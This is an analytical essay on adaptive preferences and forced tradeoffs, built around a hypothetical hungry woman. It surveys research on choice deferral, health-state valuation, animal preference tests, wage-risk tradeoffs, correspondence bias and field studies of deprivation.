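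The paradox matters because health services use such ratings to decide how to spend money. One argument for ignoring the patients' ratings is that they express adaptive preferences. Mitchell replies that none of the main accounts of adaptive preferences shows these ratings to be irrational. In her terms, patients have *adapted* preferences, which need not be *adaptive* ones. Stramondo (2021), in *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability*, likewise rejects blanket claims that disabled people's assessments of their own lives are distorted.

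Rating a life highly does not show a preference for it over the alternatives. A man who has used a wheelchair for ten years may rate his life 8 out of 10, while a stranger guesses 4. His rating does not show whether he would take a treatment that let him walk. He might take it at once, or he might decline because he does not want to disturb the life he has built. To find out, someone has to ask him to compare life with and without the treatment, and he can be content with his current life whichever he prefers.

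People can also be content with a condition and angry about how others treat them because of it. Begon observes that many disabled people value features of their lives that outsiders pity, but that few value the exclusion and stigma. A deaf woman may have no wish to hear and still want an employer to stop rejecting her because she is deaf.

If the hungry woman adapts, her small meals may trouble her less each year. But she has come to prefer them only if she would now turn down enough food for both. She also differs from many of the people who interest Mitchell, because a person can live very well with a disability, while malnutrition keeps damaging the body even after someone stops noticing it. Her calm would be a good guide to how she feels, but not to her health.

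Baber cites the Stockholm hostages as people whose preferences really changed. They worked at the bank that Jan-Erik Olsson robbed in 1973, and he and an accomplice, Clark Olofsson, held them in the vault. One hostage, Kristin Ehnmark, telephoned the prime minister, Olof Palme, and begged him to let her leave with the robbers in a getaway car. After the police freed the hostages, some of them defended the robbers. Ehnmark later met Olofsson several times, and their families became friends. In 2009 she said that in such a situation "all your values, the morals you have, change in some way".

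Baber finds it telling that the hostages did not jump at the chance to escape. The phone call does not settle whether Ehnmark liked the robbers, because she may have thought that a rescue would be more dangerous than a drive with them. In that case she was choosing the least bad option, and her call is no more evidence that she liked the robbers than eating small meals is evidence that someone likes hunger. Her later friendship with Olofsson is better evidence, because she was free by then and fear of being hurt in the vault can't explain why she kept seeing him.

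Even the friendship shows only that her attitude to the man had changed, not that she would rather be a captive than free. Stockholm syndrome is rare, and Baber thinks adaptive preferences among poor women are too, but we can't infer from one bank robbery how common such changes are after twenty years of poverty.

### Telling the states apart

Each state responds to different things, so an observer who knows the hungry woman well might work out which one she is in. The table gives the likely results, assuming that only one reason applies.

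| Why she eats little | There is enough food for two | A nurse explains what women need | She can eat unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food is short | Eats more | No change | No change |
| She thinks women need little | No change | Eats more | No change |
| She wants to be seen as a good wife | No change | No change | Eats more |
| Self-denial is part of who she is | No change | No change | No change |

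The bottom row calls for caution because it identifies an adaptive value only by ruling out other explanations. A woman may also leave good food uneaten because she suspects a trick or expects the supply to stop next month. Baber thinks that people who have always been poor may be slow to take up an improvement because experience has taught them that such schemes fail. She compares them with working-class Americans who ask for jobs in coal mines. She doubts that these workers prefer coal to green energy, and suspects that they don't believe the green jobs will come. Shame would be better evidence of a value than refusal, because distrust would not explain why a woman who eats a full meal alone then feels that she has betrayed herself.

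Asking her directly helps, but Baber's doubt about the surveys on wife-beating applies here too. A woman who says that a wife should eat less may be reporting the village's rule, her own opinion, or both.

The tests can fail completely when two reasons are present at once. Suppose food is short and the woman believes that women need little. She will still eat little if a scheme brings more food but she keeps her belief, or if a nurse corrects the belief but no more food arrives. An observer who tries each remedy separately will conclude that neither works, although together they would get her to eat properly.

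One state can also look like another because people can want the same thing for different reasons. A woman may care about her reputation for its own sake, or only because her husband will throw her out if she loses it. In either case, she would eat more in secret. But if she cares only because she fears being thrown out, she is making an adaptive choice, and she would stop worrying about her reputation if she had her own income and home.

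One of these states can also lead to another. Suppose a woman goes hungry at first because she has no choice. Wanting food she can't have is painful, so after some years she tells herself that she doesn't need much. When the household has enough, she leaves her share for a week, then tries it, and from then on eats as much as her husband. Baber would conclude that she had preferred a full dinner all along and had been deceiving herself. Someone else might reply that she had stopped preferring it and that tasting it restored the preference. What she ate is consistent with both accounts.

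## Measuring preferences when every option is bad

An investigator who has seen the hungry woman eat a small meal knows which option she took, but not how she ranks the options she lacks or whether she dislikes the ones she has. He can't wait years for her household to grow richer, but he could let her decline to choose, compare her options with a fixed point such as death, see what she would give up to escape them, or ask her. Each of these methods can mislead him when all her options are bad.

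### Letting people decline

Most experiments and many surveys make people pick an option. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) objects that forced comparisons treat a choice someone made while torn or indifferent as the same endorsement as a decisive judgement. An obvious remedy is to let people decline to choose.

In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) tested whether people choose more consistently when they can put off a decision. In two experiments at the University of St Andrews, participants saw 26 menus, each with two to five headsets from a set of five. The headsets cost about the same but had different strengths. One group had to choose from every menu, while the other could also answer "I'm not choosing now".

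At the end, a computer drew one of the menus for each participant, who then had to pick a headset from it. One participant in four won the headset they picked. Winners who had put off the decision lost only £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second, while those who changed an earlier choice lost £4 or £6.

Of the 128 people who had to choose every time, 57 per cent never broke the weak axiom, compared with 71 per cent of the 154 who could delay. The difference was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level when the researchers combined the two experiments, but not in either one alone. About a third of the people who could delay did so at least once, and they delayed at nearly half of their menus.

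People who put off decisions have fewer chances to contradict themselves, which could explain much of the difference. To adjust for this, the researchers simulated people choosing at random from the same menus and subtracted the share of these simulated people who were consistent. This reduced the gap from 14 percentage points to about 4. In a third experiment, which used lotteries instead of headsets, the groups did not differ significantly overall.

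The researchers also used a personality questionnaire to compare the most indecisive third of participants with the most decisive third. When participants had to choose, only 47 per cent of the indecisive group were fully consistent, against 70 per cent of the decisive group. When they could delay, the figures were 78 and 72 per cent. Forcing a choice therefore seems to produce inconsistency mainly in people who find decisions hard.

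A person who declines to choose between two options may be unable to compare them, or may think they are equally good. Gerasimou (2021), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, tried to distinguish these states by letting people choose more than one option. The experiment had 282 participants, and the analysis covers 273 of them. Each participant saw 50 menus made from six pairs of gift cards, and half could also delay choosing for a small fee.

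Suppose someone takes only options that she ranks at least as high as everything else on the menu, and delays if there are none. If she is indifferent between tea and coffee, she will take both or neither whenever both are available. If she can't compare them, she will never take either while the other is available. So when tea and coffee are the only options, she will take both if she is indifferent and delay if she can't compare them.

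In a summary published with the data, Gerasimou (2026) reports that about 55 per cent of participants came close to following one of three models. Utility maximization, which requires a complete ranking, best explained the choices of 33 per cent of all participants, and two models with incomplete rankings best explained those of 22 per cent. So people's choices can reveal gaps in their rankings, at least when researchers give them a way to express the gaps.

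However, these experiments used headsets and gift cards. Gerasimou expected everyone to want the gift cards, so he could reasonably attribute delays to indecision. When the options are bad, people may also be reluctant to choose because neither is good enough. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) distinguishes this reluctance from being unable to choose because the options are too similar, and from being torn between good and bad features. The hungry woman could decline for any of these reasons, and an observer who only sees her decline can't tell which.

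### When "neither" is not available

Some menus in the first headset experiment contained only one headset. Delaying the decision at these menus was pointless, because people would have to take the same headset later and might lose £1. Yet 58 people did so at least once. Costa-Gomes and colleagues left them out of the main analysis because these delays made it unclear what the same people meant by delaying at larger menus. They may have disliked the headset or misunderstood the rules, but they can't have preferred going without it, because that was not an option.

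The same problem arises when an interviewer asks the hungry woman whether she would rather eat little or lose the wage, and she says "neither". That evening she will still eat either a small meal or a full one. Her answer may express dislike, indecision or a wish for a third option, but she has not chosen one.

Declining every option, like paying to leave a menu, can show that she ranks what happens next at least as high as each option she turned down. But if she ends up eating little anyway after declining, her refusal shows only that she ranks eating little at least as high as losing the wage. We could have learned that by making her choose between the two.

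A researcher can learn something from a choice of "neither" by giving it its own outcome. Suppose he offers people £5 to hold a hand in icy water or £5 to listen to a loud noise, and lets them leave unpaid. A person who leaves has ranked going home without the money above doing either task for £5. But a person who stays may still hate the task, because she may need the £5 for the bus, which makes leaving a bad option too.

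### Choosing and rejecting

When there are only two options, taking one means rejecting the other, so it should make no difference whether an interviewer asks the hungry woman which she would take or which she would refuse.

Shafir (1993), in *Choosing versus rejecting*, reported that people's answers can depend on whether they are asked to choose an option or reject one. He gave people pairs of options in which one, the "enriched" option, had more good features and more bad features than the other. His best-known problem concerned two divorced parents in a custody dispute. One parent was average in every way. The other had a high income and a very close relationship with the child, but travelled a lot for work and had minor health problems. Of the people asked who should get custody, 64 per cent named the second parent, as did 55 per cent of those asked who should be denied it.

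If the wording made no difference, those percentages would add up to about 100, but they add up to 119. Shafir explained this by compatibility, the idea that people look for reasons to choose an option when choosing and reasons to reject one when rejecting. Good features therefore count for more when people choose, and bad features count for more when they reject.

The wording of the question would matter a great deal when every option is bad. Asking the hungry woman which option she refuses might draw her attention to the worst thing about each, while asking which she takes might draw it to the wage or the full meal. She could give opposite rankings in response to the two questions even though nothing about her situation had changed.

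But later researchers have struggled to repeat the finding. Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated well-known experiments in many places, found a small effect in the opposite direction. In *Accentuation and compatibility*, Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues (2021) repeated all eight of Shafir's problems. The entry for *Choosing versus rejecting* in FORRT's public record of replications gives the 2021 sample as 1,026 people and lists both attempts as failures.

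Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, reply that reusing the same wording decades later is not the same as running the same experiment, because features that were attractive in 1993 may no longer be. For example, a parent who travels for work may make a different impression on people who are used to video calls. Shafir and Cheek wrote new versions with updated features and report that these fully replicate the original findings. FORRT lists the outcome as mixed.

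Their objection is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, since its defenders can always explain a failure by saying the features need updating again. It would help if independent researchers measured how good or bad people thought each feature was before running the experiment. *Accentuation explains the difference between choice and rejection better than compatibility* offers a rival explanation, in which differences between options, good or bad, weigh more heavily when people choose than when they reject.

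An investigator can still ask both questions, preferably on different days. If the woman's answers conflict, he should hesitate to conclude that she has a firm ranking. If they agree, he knows more about how she ranks the options, but not about whether she likes the one she ranks first.

### A zero for health

Choices lack a natural zero point, but researchers who assign values to health states for economic decisions set one. They give full health a value of 1 and being dead a value of 0. A negative value means that people consider the state worse than being dead.

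In the *time trade-off* method, an interviewer describes a health state *h* and asks how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in *h*. If the answer is *x* years, then

10 × *u*(*h*) = *x* × 1, so *u*(*h*) = *x*/10.

Suppose a man with severe back pain would accept seven healthy years instead of ten years with the pain. The value of his state is 7/10, or 0.7.

This question doesn't work for a state that he considers worse than death, since he would not want ten years of it on any terms. In the traditional version of the method, the interviewer then offers him a different choice. He can die now, or live for *y* years in *h* followed by 10 − *y* years in full health. The interviewer varies *y* until he finds the two equally good. At that point the whole ten years are worth as much as being dead, which is 0:

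*y* × *u*(*h*) + (10 − *y*) × 1 = 0, so *u*(*h*) = −(10 − *y*)/*y*.

Suppose he would need four healthy years to make up for six years in *h*. Then *u*(*h*) = −4/6, or about −0.67.

The negative values can become very large. If he would need nine years and nine months of health to make up for three months in *h*, the value is −9.75/0.25 = −39. A few such answers would dominate any average, so researchers have often replaced the formula with −(10 − *y*)/10, which can't go below −1. That turns −39 into −0.975 and −0.67 into −0.4. But a number on this new scale no longer has the meaning it had under the original question, and a drop of 0.1 below zero need not be as bad as a drop of 0.1 above it.

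In a newer version, *lead-time* trade-off, the person compares *x* healthy years with ten healthy years followed by ten years in *h*. If he finds them equally good at *x* = 6, then 10 + 10*u*(*h*) = 6, so *u*(*h*) = −0.4. The interviewer no longer has to change the question halfway, but the scale still has a floor of −1. Someone who would give up all ten healthy years to avoid *h* gets that score even if he would have given up twenty.

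All these formulas assume that two years in a state are exactly twice as good or bad as one. Someone may be able to bear a month of severe pain but not ten years of it. People also consider more than their own health. A mother who refuses to give up a single year may be thinking about who would bring up her children, and a religious man may refuse to call anything worse than death.

The method solves the problem of the missing zero, because the hungry woman could say whether she would rather be dead than go on as she is. But she would probably say no. Her life with small meals might have a value of 0.8, well above zero, and she could still hate being hungry. Hardly anyone who calls an option undesirable means that it is worse than death.

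### Animals and the lesser of two evils

Animal welfare researchers can't interview their subjects, so they have had to think hard about what choices reveal. In 1965 a British government committee advised against keeping hens on fine chicken wire and recommended a heavier mesh. When Barry Hughes and Arthur Black let hens choose in 1973, the hens preferred the chicken wire.

The experiment gave good reason to doubt the committee's guess about which floor hens would find more comfortable. But a hen that stands on chicken wire rather than heavy mesh might prefer earth to both. Animal scientists call this the problem of the *lesser of two evils*. Offering earth as a third option would show whether the hen prefers it, but not whether she finds chicken wire unpleasant.

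One way to measure how much animals want something is to make them work for it. In *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink* (2001), Georgia Mason, Jonathan Cooper and Clare Clarebrough let mink push through weighted doors to reach resources including toys, another nest and a pool of water. The researchers made the doors heavier to measure how much effort the mink would make for each resource. The mink worked hardest for the pool. When the researchers shut them out of it for a day, their cortisol, a stress hormone, rose about as much as when they were shut out from their food.

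The effort an animal makes to get from one place to another measures how much better the second place is for it, not how good either place is. A mink that pushes a heavy door may be trying to reach the pool or to get away from its cage. The researchers also gave the mink an empty compartment, which helps to distinguish these motives. If an animal works as hard to reach an empty space as to reach a pool, it probably wants to get out or to have more room. The cortisol result is a different kind of evidence because it concerns how an animal reacts when it can't have something, rather than which option it takes.

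Avoidance tests come closer to measuring whether something is bad. Mohan Raj and Neville Gregory offered pigs apples in a box that sometimes contained gas. The pigs went in readily when the box held air, but most avoided it when it contained 90 per cent carbon dioxide, even after a day without food. Because they could stay out and did not have to choose between two gases, their avoidance shows that the gas was bad enough to outweigh the apples even when they were hungry.

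If the pigs had gone in, the result would have been harder to interpret, because they might have disliked the gas but wanted the apples more. Hungrier pigs would be more likely to go in despite disliking the gas. The hungry woman is in a similar situation. She accepts hunger because the household needs the wage, and she will accept more of it if the need grows. Her acceptance therefore becomes weaker evidence of how she feels about hunger as the household's need increases.

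Jeffrey Rushen used another measure in the 1980s, the speed at which sheep ran down a narrow passage. At the end, a handler restrained them or immobilised them with an electric current. Over repeated runs, the sheep that received the current became much slower. Sheep that run down the passage and leave without treatment provide a baseline, so the researcher doesn't have to compare bad treatments only with each other. The researcher still chooses the baseline, however, and a sheep may dislike the passage itself.

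### Pay for dangerous work

Economists use pay for dangerous jobs to estimate how much people would give up to be safer. Suppose two jobs are alike except that one carries an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death each year and pays $800 more. The *value of a statistical life* is the extra pay divided by the extra risk:

VSL = Δ*w*/Δ*p* = $800/0.0001 = $8 million.

If 10,000 people take the riskier job, employers pay them $8 million more in total and, on average, one more worker dies. The $8 million is called the value of a "statistical" life because each worker has accepted a small risk of death for a small sum, and nobody has agreed to die for $8 million.

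Real jobs differ in many ways besides risk, so economists use statistical methods to compare workers with similar education, experience and other characteristics. Kip Viscusi and Joseph Aldy (2003), in *The Value of a Statistical Life*, reviewed more than 60 studies from ten countries and found that the American estimates had a median of about $7 million in 2000 dollars. Governments use such figures to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

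The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, in *Values, Risks, and Market Norms* (1988), objects to treating these wages as the price workers put on their lives. Many people in dangerous jobs don't think they have freely traded safety for money. They feel trapped and take the work because they have families to support. Anderson thinks economists overlook this when they treat the choice as a private judgement of how much the workers' safety is worth.

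The arithmetic shows how much depends on the menu. Imagine a town with two employers. A laundry pays $10,000 a year with a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, and a quarry pays $10,100 with a 3 in 10,000 risk. A woman who turns down the laundry for the quarry accepts an extra risk of 0.0002 for $100, so she values her safety at a rate of at most

$100/0.0002 = $500,000 per statistical life.

Now suppose the laundry had no vacancies. Her alternative to the quarry was no job at all, so she accepted a risk of 0.0003 to avoid losing $10,100. The same calculation gives an upper limit of about $33.7 million, which is so high that it places almost no limit on how much she values her safety. It isn't a plausible price either, because losing a whole income is not a small trade. An economist who wrongly assumed that the laundry was hiring would conclude that she cares very little about the risk of being killed.

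Economists have a good reply to part of Anderson's objection. The estimate only requires that enough workers can move between safer and riskier jobs to make dangerous employers pay more. Workers don't have to like their options or feel free. A tradeoff can also matter for policy even if poverty shapes it. Suppose a rule would make the quarry as safe as the laundry, but the quarry would cut wages by $300 to pass on the cost. A worker who would give up only $100 for that much safety would be worse off by her own ranking, and telling her that her life is worth more than $500,000 would not make up for the lost wages.

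This reply is most convincing when workers pay for their own safety and had a real alternative, and much less convincing when the quarry owner would pay. A poor worker may give up little money for safety because she needs every dollar for food, not because her death would be a smaller loss. If a government used her wages to decide how much to spend on protecting her, it would spend less on poor people because they are poor. Agencies can avoid this by using the same figure for everyone, but then they are no longer just respecting each worker's own tradeoffs.

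### Asking about options people lack

An investigator can ask the hungry woman whether she would eat more if there were enough food for two, and might learn more about her preferences from her answer than from watching her meals for a year.

Khader argues that development workers who suspect an adaptive preference should discuss it with the people concerned instead of settling the matter themselves. Those people often know about costs and benefits that an outsider can't see, and they may have good reasons to reject what the outsider thinks would help them. Conversation also matters for the third condition of Khader's definition, because an outsider can't judge whether a person might be persuaded to change her preference without giving her a chance to respond.

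Good questions name both options and hold the rest of the respondent's situation fixed. "Would you like more food?" is too vague, because she may wonder whether her husband would lose his job or the neighbours would find out. A better question is "If your husband earned enough to feed you both, how would you share the food?" The investigator can then change one detail at a time, for example by asking what she would do if nobody could see her eat, or if her mother-in-law were at the table.

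He should also ask what she thinks would happen if she took each of her options. Asking Vasanti where she could go might have uncovered her mistake about her family, whereas asking whether she preferred her marriage to destitution would not have.

Answers to these questions contain errors of their own, since people can say they would pay for something without having to pay for it. James Murphy and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, compared what people said they would pay with what they or others paid in 28 studies. The typical hypothetical figure was 1.35 times the real one. That is a modest error for a familiar product, but it doesn't show how well a woman can predict what she would do in a life she has never led.

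People also have reasons not to be frank. A woman may tell an aid worker that she wants whatever his organisation provides, in the hope of receiving it. If her husband is in the next room, she may say that she is content. A private interview reduces the pressure from her husband, but she may still hope for aid. She has less reason to please the interviewer if he has nothing to distribute and tells her so.

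Researchers sometimes use a *list experiment* to measure views that people are reluctant to admit. For example, they might divide women at random into two groups. One group hears four harmless statements, and the other hears the same four plus "A wife deserves less food than her husband". Each woman says only how many statements she agrees with, not which ones. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.4, the difference of 0.3 means that about 30 per cent of the women agree with the added statement. Individual answers stay private, so the method can't show what any particular woman thinks.

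Some answers are poor evidence of preference because people know too little about the option. A woman may turn down a clinic because it would take her a day to find out what it does. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (2025) points out that choices do not reliably show preferences when it takes people too much time or effort to process information about the options. It proposes adding bets to standard ways of asking what people want, but leaves testing this on real people to future work. In a village, an investigator could more simply take her to see the clinic, pay for her time and then ask again.

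### Starting from a single choice

An investigator who has seen only that the woman ate a small meal could proceed as follows:

1. **Record the act without an attitude.** He should write "She ate a small meal", not "She prefers small meals".
2. **List her options twice.** One list contains what she thinks she can do and what she expects to follow. The other contains what he can confirm. If they differ, her choice is evidence about the first list only.
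3. **Name the comparison.** He can tentatively write "She ranks eating little above losing the wage" if she saw both as possible. If she hesitates, or answers differently when he asks what she would refuse, he should leave open that she has no settled ranking.
4. **Choose a reference point and state it.** He might ask how her present meals compare with what she regards as an ordinary dinner. "Worse than an ordinary dinner" is a more useful finding than "bad", because a reader can see what it means.
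5. **Ask about one missing option at a time.** He should do so in private, describe what it would cost her and who would know, and ask for her reasons.
6. **Look for conduct that costs her something.** If she walks for a day to register for food, or eats in secret at some risk, that is stronger evidence than a polite answer. If she does neither, he should first check whether she could.
7. **Say what would change his mind.** If he thinks that she would eat more with enough for two, a field trial that supplies the food could prove him wrong. Until then, he should report her ranking of the missing option as her own statement or as his guess, whichever it is.

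## Finding the source of harmful behaviour

A field trial that brought enough food for two into the hungry woman's house would also test Engel's inference that when a person faces a forced tradeoff, behaviour that keeps her deprived comes mainly from the options she has. If Engel is right, an observer who wants to know why the woman goes hungry should look at the wage and the price of rice before looking for anything wrong with her attitudes.

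However, every choice depends on both a menu, which sets the available options, and a ranking, which determines which of them is chosen. It is therefore unclear what it means for a choice to come "mainly" from one of them.

### Hungry rather than what?

In *Forms of Explanation* (1981), the philosopher Alan Garfinkel retells a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton. A priest asked Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton said that was where the money was. The priest wanted to know why he robbed banks instead of earning an honest living, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks instead of, say, grocery shops.

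The hungry woman's small meals also raise several questions, and they have different answers.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Why does she go hungry rather than eat well and keep the wage? | The menu does not include eating well and keeping the wage. |
| Why does she go hungry rather than lose the wage? | She ranks losing the wage lower. |
| Why does she go hungry rather than her husband? | He will lose his job if he eats too little. |

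The question about her husband needs the most care. Suppose husband and wife did the same work for the same pay, and the household could get by if either of them ate properly. If she still always went without, their options could not explain why it was her. Her own preferences might explain it, or her husband's, or his mother's. Even then, an observer should ask what happens when she takes the larger share. If her husband hits her for it, the two of them don't have the same options.

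Engel's inference is strongest as an explanation of why a person is deprived at all. In a forced tradeoff, how she ranks the basic goods determines which one she lacks, but no ranking would give her all of them. If the hungry woman decided that her own dinner mattered most, she would eat well, but the household would lose its income.

This follows from the definition of a forced tradeoff, but her ranking may still do harm, because some inadequate options are much worse than others. Suppose a woman could eat a meal that scores 4 for nutrition, just below the basic level of 5, but she eats one that scores 1 so that her husband can have a second helping he doesn't need. She faces a forced tradeoff because even the better meal is inadequate, but most of the shortfall comes from what she thinks she deserves.

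The argument also concerns the options a person really has. Vasanti stayed with her violent husband for years partly because she was mistaken about what her options were.

Other people's values can also shape a person's options. The village woman's neighbours look down on wives who go out to work, so she would face their disapproval if she took a job, even if she thinks they are wrong. Poverty is therefore not the only thing shaping her options, and changing them may require changing her neighbours' minds.

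### Psychologizing the structural

In her 2011 book, Khader uses the term *psychologizing the structural* for the mistake of treating a choice as a person's considered preference when she may only be making the best of a bad situation. An aid worker makes this mistake if he sees a woman eating small meals, concludes that she thinks little of herself, and signs her up for a course in self-esteem.

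Khader gives a related example of a woman who has unprotected sex with her husband although she may catch HIV from him. She may have worked out that if she refused, he would get angry and she would lose the income and physical safety she depends on. An outsider could instead suppose that she doesn't care about her health or can't stand up for herself. Khader also discusses critics who think that theorists of adaptive preference rely on colonial stereotypes when they explain such behaviour by women in poor countries. She thinks this criticism matters in practice, because a development worker who believes the stereotype may recommend something useless.

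Aid workers are not the only people who make this mistake. Social psychologists have studied a general version of it, called the *correspondence bias*. Gilbert and Malone write that people who see someone behave in a certain way often conclude that the person was predisposed to do so, even when logic suggests they should not.

In the classic experiment, reported in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, Jones and Harris (1967) gave 51 American students a short essay about Fidel Castro's Cuba, presented as an answer from a politics exam. Some read that the exam question required the writer to defend Cuba, or to criticize it. Others read that it let the writer choose. The students then estimated the writer's true attitude on a scale from 10, strongly against Castro, to 70, strongly for him.

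| Essay | Writer chose the side | Exam question set the side |
|---|---|---|
| For Castro | 59.6 | 44.1 |
| Against Castro | 17.4 | 22.9 |

The two figures in the right-hand column differ by 21 points, but they would be about the same if the students had ignored the content of the assigned essays. The figures are closer together than those for writers who chose their side, so the students did make some allowance for the instructions. The students also disagreed widely about the writer who had to defend Castro, and some seem to have disregarded the essay almost entirely.

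Jones and Harris wondered whether some students had been inattentive or had doubted the cover story. In a second experiment, they had some participants write an assigned speech before judging someone else's, and the tendency persisted. *Cultural variation in correspondence bias*, an entry in FORRT's public record of replications, lists Many Labs 2's successful replication of a later essay-writing study.

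Whether the students reasoned badly is less certain. Jennings (2010), in *Determining the Internal Consistency of Attitude Attributions*, worked out what an observer should conclude if writers compromise between their own opinion and the one requested. Let *a* be the writer's attitude and *p* the position the teacher asks for, both from −4 to 4, and let *s* be the strength of the pressure, from 0 to 1. The essay the observer should expect is then

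*a*(1 − *s*) + *ps*.

Suppose the teacher asks for a favourable essay, *p* = 2, and the pressure is moderate, *s* = 0.5. An opponent with an attitude of −2 would tend to write a neutral essay, because −2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 0. A supporter with an attitude of 2 would tend to write one at 2, so an essay at 2 is some evidence that the writer is a supporter. Everyone writes the same thing only when *s* = 1, and in that case the essay is no evidence of the writer's opinion.

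This model reproduces the pattern that Jones and Harris found, given plausible assumptions about how many Americans supported Castro. Walker, Smith and Vul (2022) also defend the observers. They argue that researchers saw errors in the classic results only because their benchmark wrongly assumed that situations and dispositions determine behaviour completely.

A consistent inference can still be wrong. Jennings accepts that observers' estimates of a writer's attitude tend to be closer to the assigned essay than to the attitude the writer reports, so observers probably misjudge how people behave under pressure. A visitor to the hungry woman's village can make the same mistake. If he thinks that any woman who really wanted her dinner would find some way to get it, he will treat small meals as evidence about what she wants. That conclusion follows from his assumption, but the assumption is false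 because nearly every woman in her position would eat little, whatever she thought of her own worth.

### The people who stayed for Hurricane Katrina

When Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, many residents were still in the city despite an order to evacuate. Michael Brown, the head of the federal emergency agency, attributed much of the death toll to people who "chose not to leave". *Why Did They “Choose” to Stay?* (Stephens, Hamedani and colleagues, 2009) reported how 461 observers viewed the residents who left and those who stayed. Of these observers, 144 were relief workers who had spent an average of three and a half weeks in the area, and the rest had watched from a distance.

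Each observer gave three words for people who had left and three for people who had stayed. Of the descriptions of those who stayed, 52 per cent mentioned a lack of resources, in words such as "poor" or "no transportation". Yet 27 per cent included a word for stubborn, and 15 per cent included one for stupid. None of the descriptions of those who left included a word for stupid, and 28 per cent included one for smart. The number of positive words minus the number of negative words averaged 0.72 for people who left and −1.75 for people who stayed.

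The relief workers judged those who stayed a little less harshly than the other observers did (−1.53 versus −1.84). They may have learned something from meeting survivors, or more sympathetic people may have been more likely to volunteer.

Observers still thought badly of a person even when they knew about the constraint. In another task, they read about a friendly, hardworking parent who stayed because the family had no close friends or relatives outside the danger zone. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated how much sense this made at 2.65 on average, compared with 3.87 for a similar parent who drove to a friend's house in another state.

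These results don't measure exactly the mistake Khader describes. Stephens and colleagues say they were studying how people make sense of an action, not how they explain its causes. An observer could also think staying made less sense because it was so dangerous, without believing that the parent wanted to stay.

Among 79 survivors the researchers interviewed, everyone who had left owned a vehicle, compared with 54 per cent of those who had stayed. Incomes averaged $35,000 among those who left and $19,500 among those who stayed. But 88 per cent of those who stayed said they had underestimated the storm, compared with 58 per cent of those who left, so beliefs probably mattered as well as cars and money.

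Some of the people who stayed did have a choice. *Hurricane Katrina* (2013), an analysis of a survey from the year after the storm, distinguishes people who could not leave from those who decided not to. Among residents who did not evacuate, Black people and those with less education were the most likely to have been unable to leave. An official planning the next evacuation would need to count the two groups separately, because only the people who could not leave needed transport.

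### What a response to new options can show

A more reliable way to find the source of behaviour is to change one possible cause and see what happens. Even a perfect experiment of this kind has limits. For example, in a hypothetical village of 100 hungry women, 60 would eat properly if they had enough food. The other 40 think wives deserve less and would keep eating little unless someone persuaded them otherwise.

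| What the village receives | Women who eat properly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Persuasion | 0 |
| Food | 60 |
| Food and persuasion | 100 |

A researcher who delivers only food will find that it helps 60 women, which shows that a lack of food was keeping them hungry. The other 40 women are still hungry, so the result doesn't rule out values as a cause in the village. A trial of persuasion alone wouldn't rule them out either, even though nobody would eat more after it.

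The example also shows why it is hard to say how much of the hunger comes from each source. Food accounts for 60 of the 100 improvements if it comes first and all 100 if it comes after persuasion. Persuasion accounts for none if it comes first and 40 if it comes after food. Engel's word "mainly" would be fair in this village in either order. But if food alone had produced 40 improvements instead of 60, food would account for 40 or 100 and persuasion for 60 or none, so whether "mainly" was fair would depend on the order.

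In real experiments, a new option can also change people's beliefs and values, so a researcher who changes only the available options may end up measuring the effects of more than one cause. Despite those limits, several field studies come quite close to testing Engel's inference.

### Money, rain and daughters

Poor mothers in Canada often eat worse than their children. McIntyre, Glanville and colleagues studied 141 single mothers in the Atlantic provinces and their 333 children in *Do low-income lone mothers compromise their nutrition to feed their children?* (2003). Dietitians spoke to each mother weekly for a month and asked what she and her children had eaten in the past day. For every nutrient the study assessed, mothers were more likely than children to get too little.

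The gap between the mothers' and children's diets widened from the week when a family had the most money for food to the week when it had the least. The children's diets improved in the third week, around the time many families received a child benefit or tax credit, but the mothers' diets did not. The mothers seem to have spent the extra money on food for the children.

These women ate badly largely because welfare payments were too low. They went short rather than their children partly because they put the children first, a ranking few people would want to correct. The third week also shows how a test of the menu can mislead, since a researcher who measured only the mothers' diets might have concluded that money made no difference to what they ate.

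The study has weaknesses as evidence about money. The decline in the mothers' own intake over the month was not statistically significant, and the study had no comparison group of higher-income mothers. One dietitian's figures were also consistently lower than the other's, so the researchers scaled them up. A later paper, *Low-income women's dietary intakes are sensitive to the depletion of household resources in one month* (Tarasuk, McIntyre and Li, 2007), supports the link that the earlier data could not confirm.

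Weather offers a cleaner test because families don't choose it. In *Consumption Smoothing and Excess Female Mortality in Rural India*, Elaina Rose (1999) compared rural households that had different rainfall when their children were small. Good rain raised girls' chances of surviving to school age relative to boys'. A wet year gives a farming family more to live on but is unlikely to change how much parents value a daughter, so scarcity was causing girls' deaths. But scarcity alone doesn't explain why girls were harmed more than boys, particularly since infant boys are biologically more fragile. Parents also valued sons above daughters, and this did the most harm to girls when families had little to live on.

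Drought also affects when girls marry. *Age of Marriage, Weather Shocks, and the Direction of Marriage Payments* (Corno, Hildebrandt and Voena, 2020) uses data on about 400,000 women in sub-Saharan Africa and India. In much of sub-Saharan Africa, the groom's family pays a bride price to the bride's family, so a family that has lost its harvest can raise money by marrying off a daughter. In India, the bride's family usually pays a dowry, so a family in the same position would have to find money for the marriage.

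The droughts reduced crop yields by 10 to 15 per cent. They raised an unmarried girl's yearly chance of becoming a child bride by 3 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa, but lowered it by 4 per cent in India. If 50 of every 1,000 such girls would otherwise have married in a given year, a drought would raise that number to between 51 and 52 in sub-Saharan Africa and lower it to 48 in India.

Parents' views about the right age for marriage don't easily explain this pattern, because a dry season would have to make African parents keener on child marriage and Indian parents less keen. The direction of the payment explains the pattern easily, although the two regions differ in many other ways that could matter.

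The effects are small, and most child marriages do not happen because of a drought, but that doesn't mean values explain the rest. The droughts lowered incomes by only 4 to 5 per cent, so they changed families' options modestly, and a family that marries off its daughter in a good year may still be very poor.

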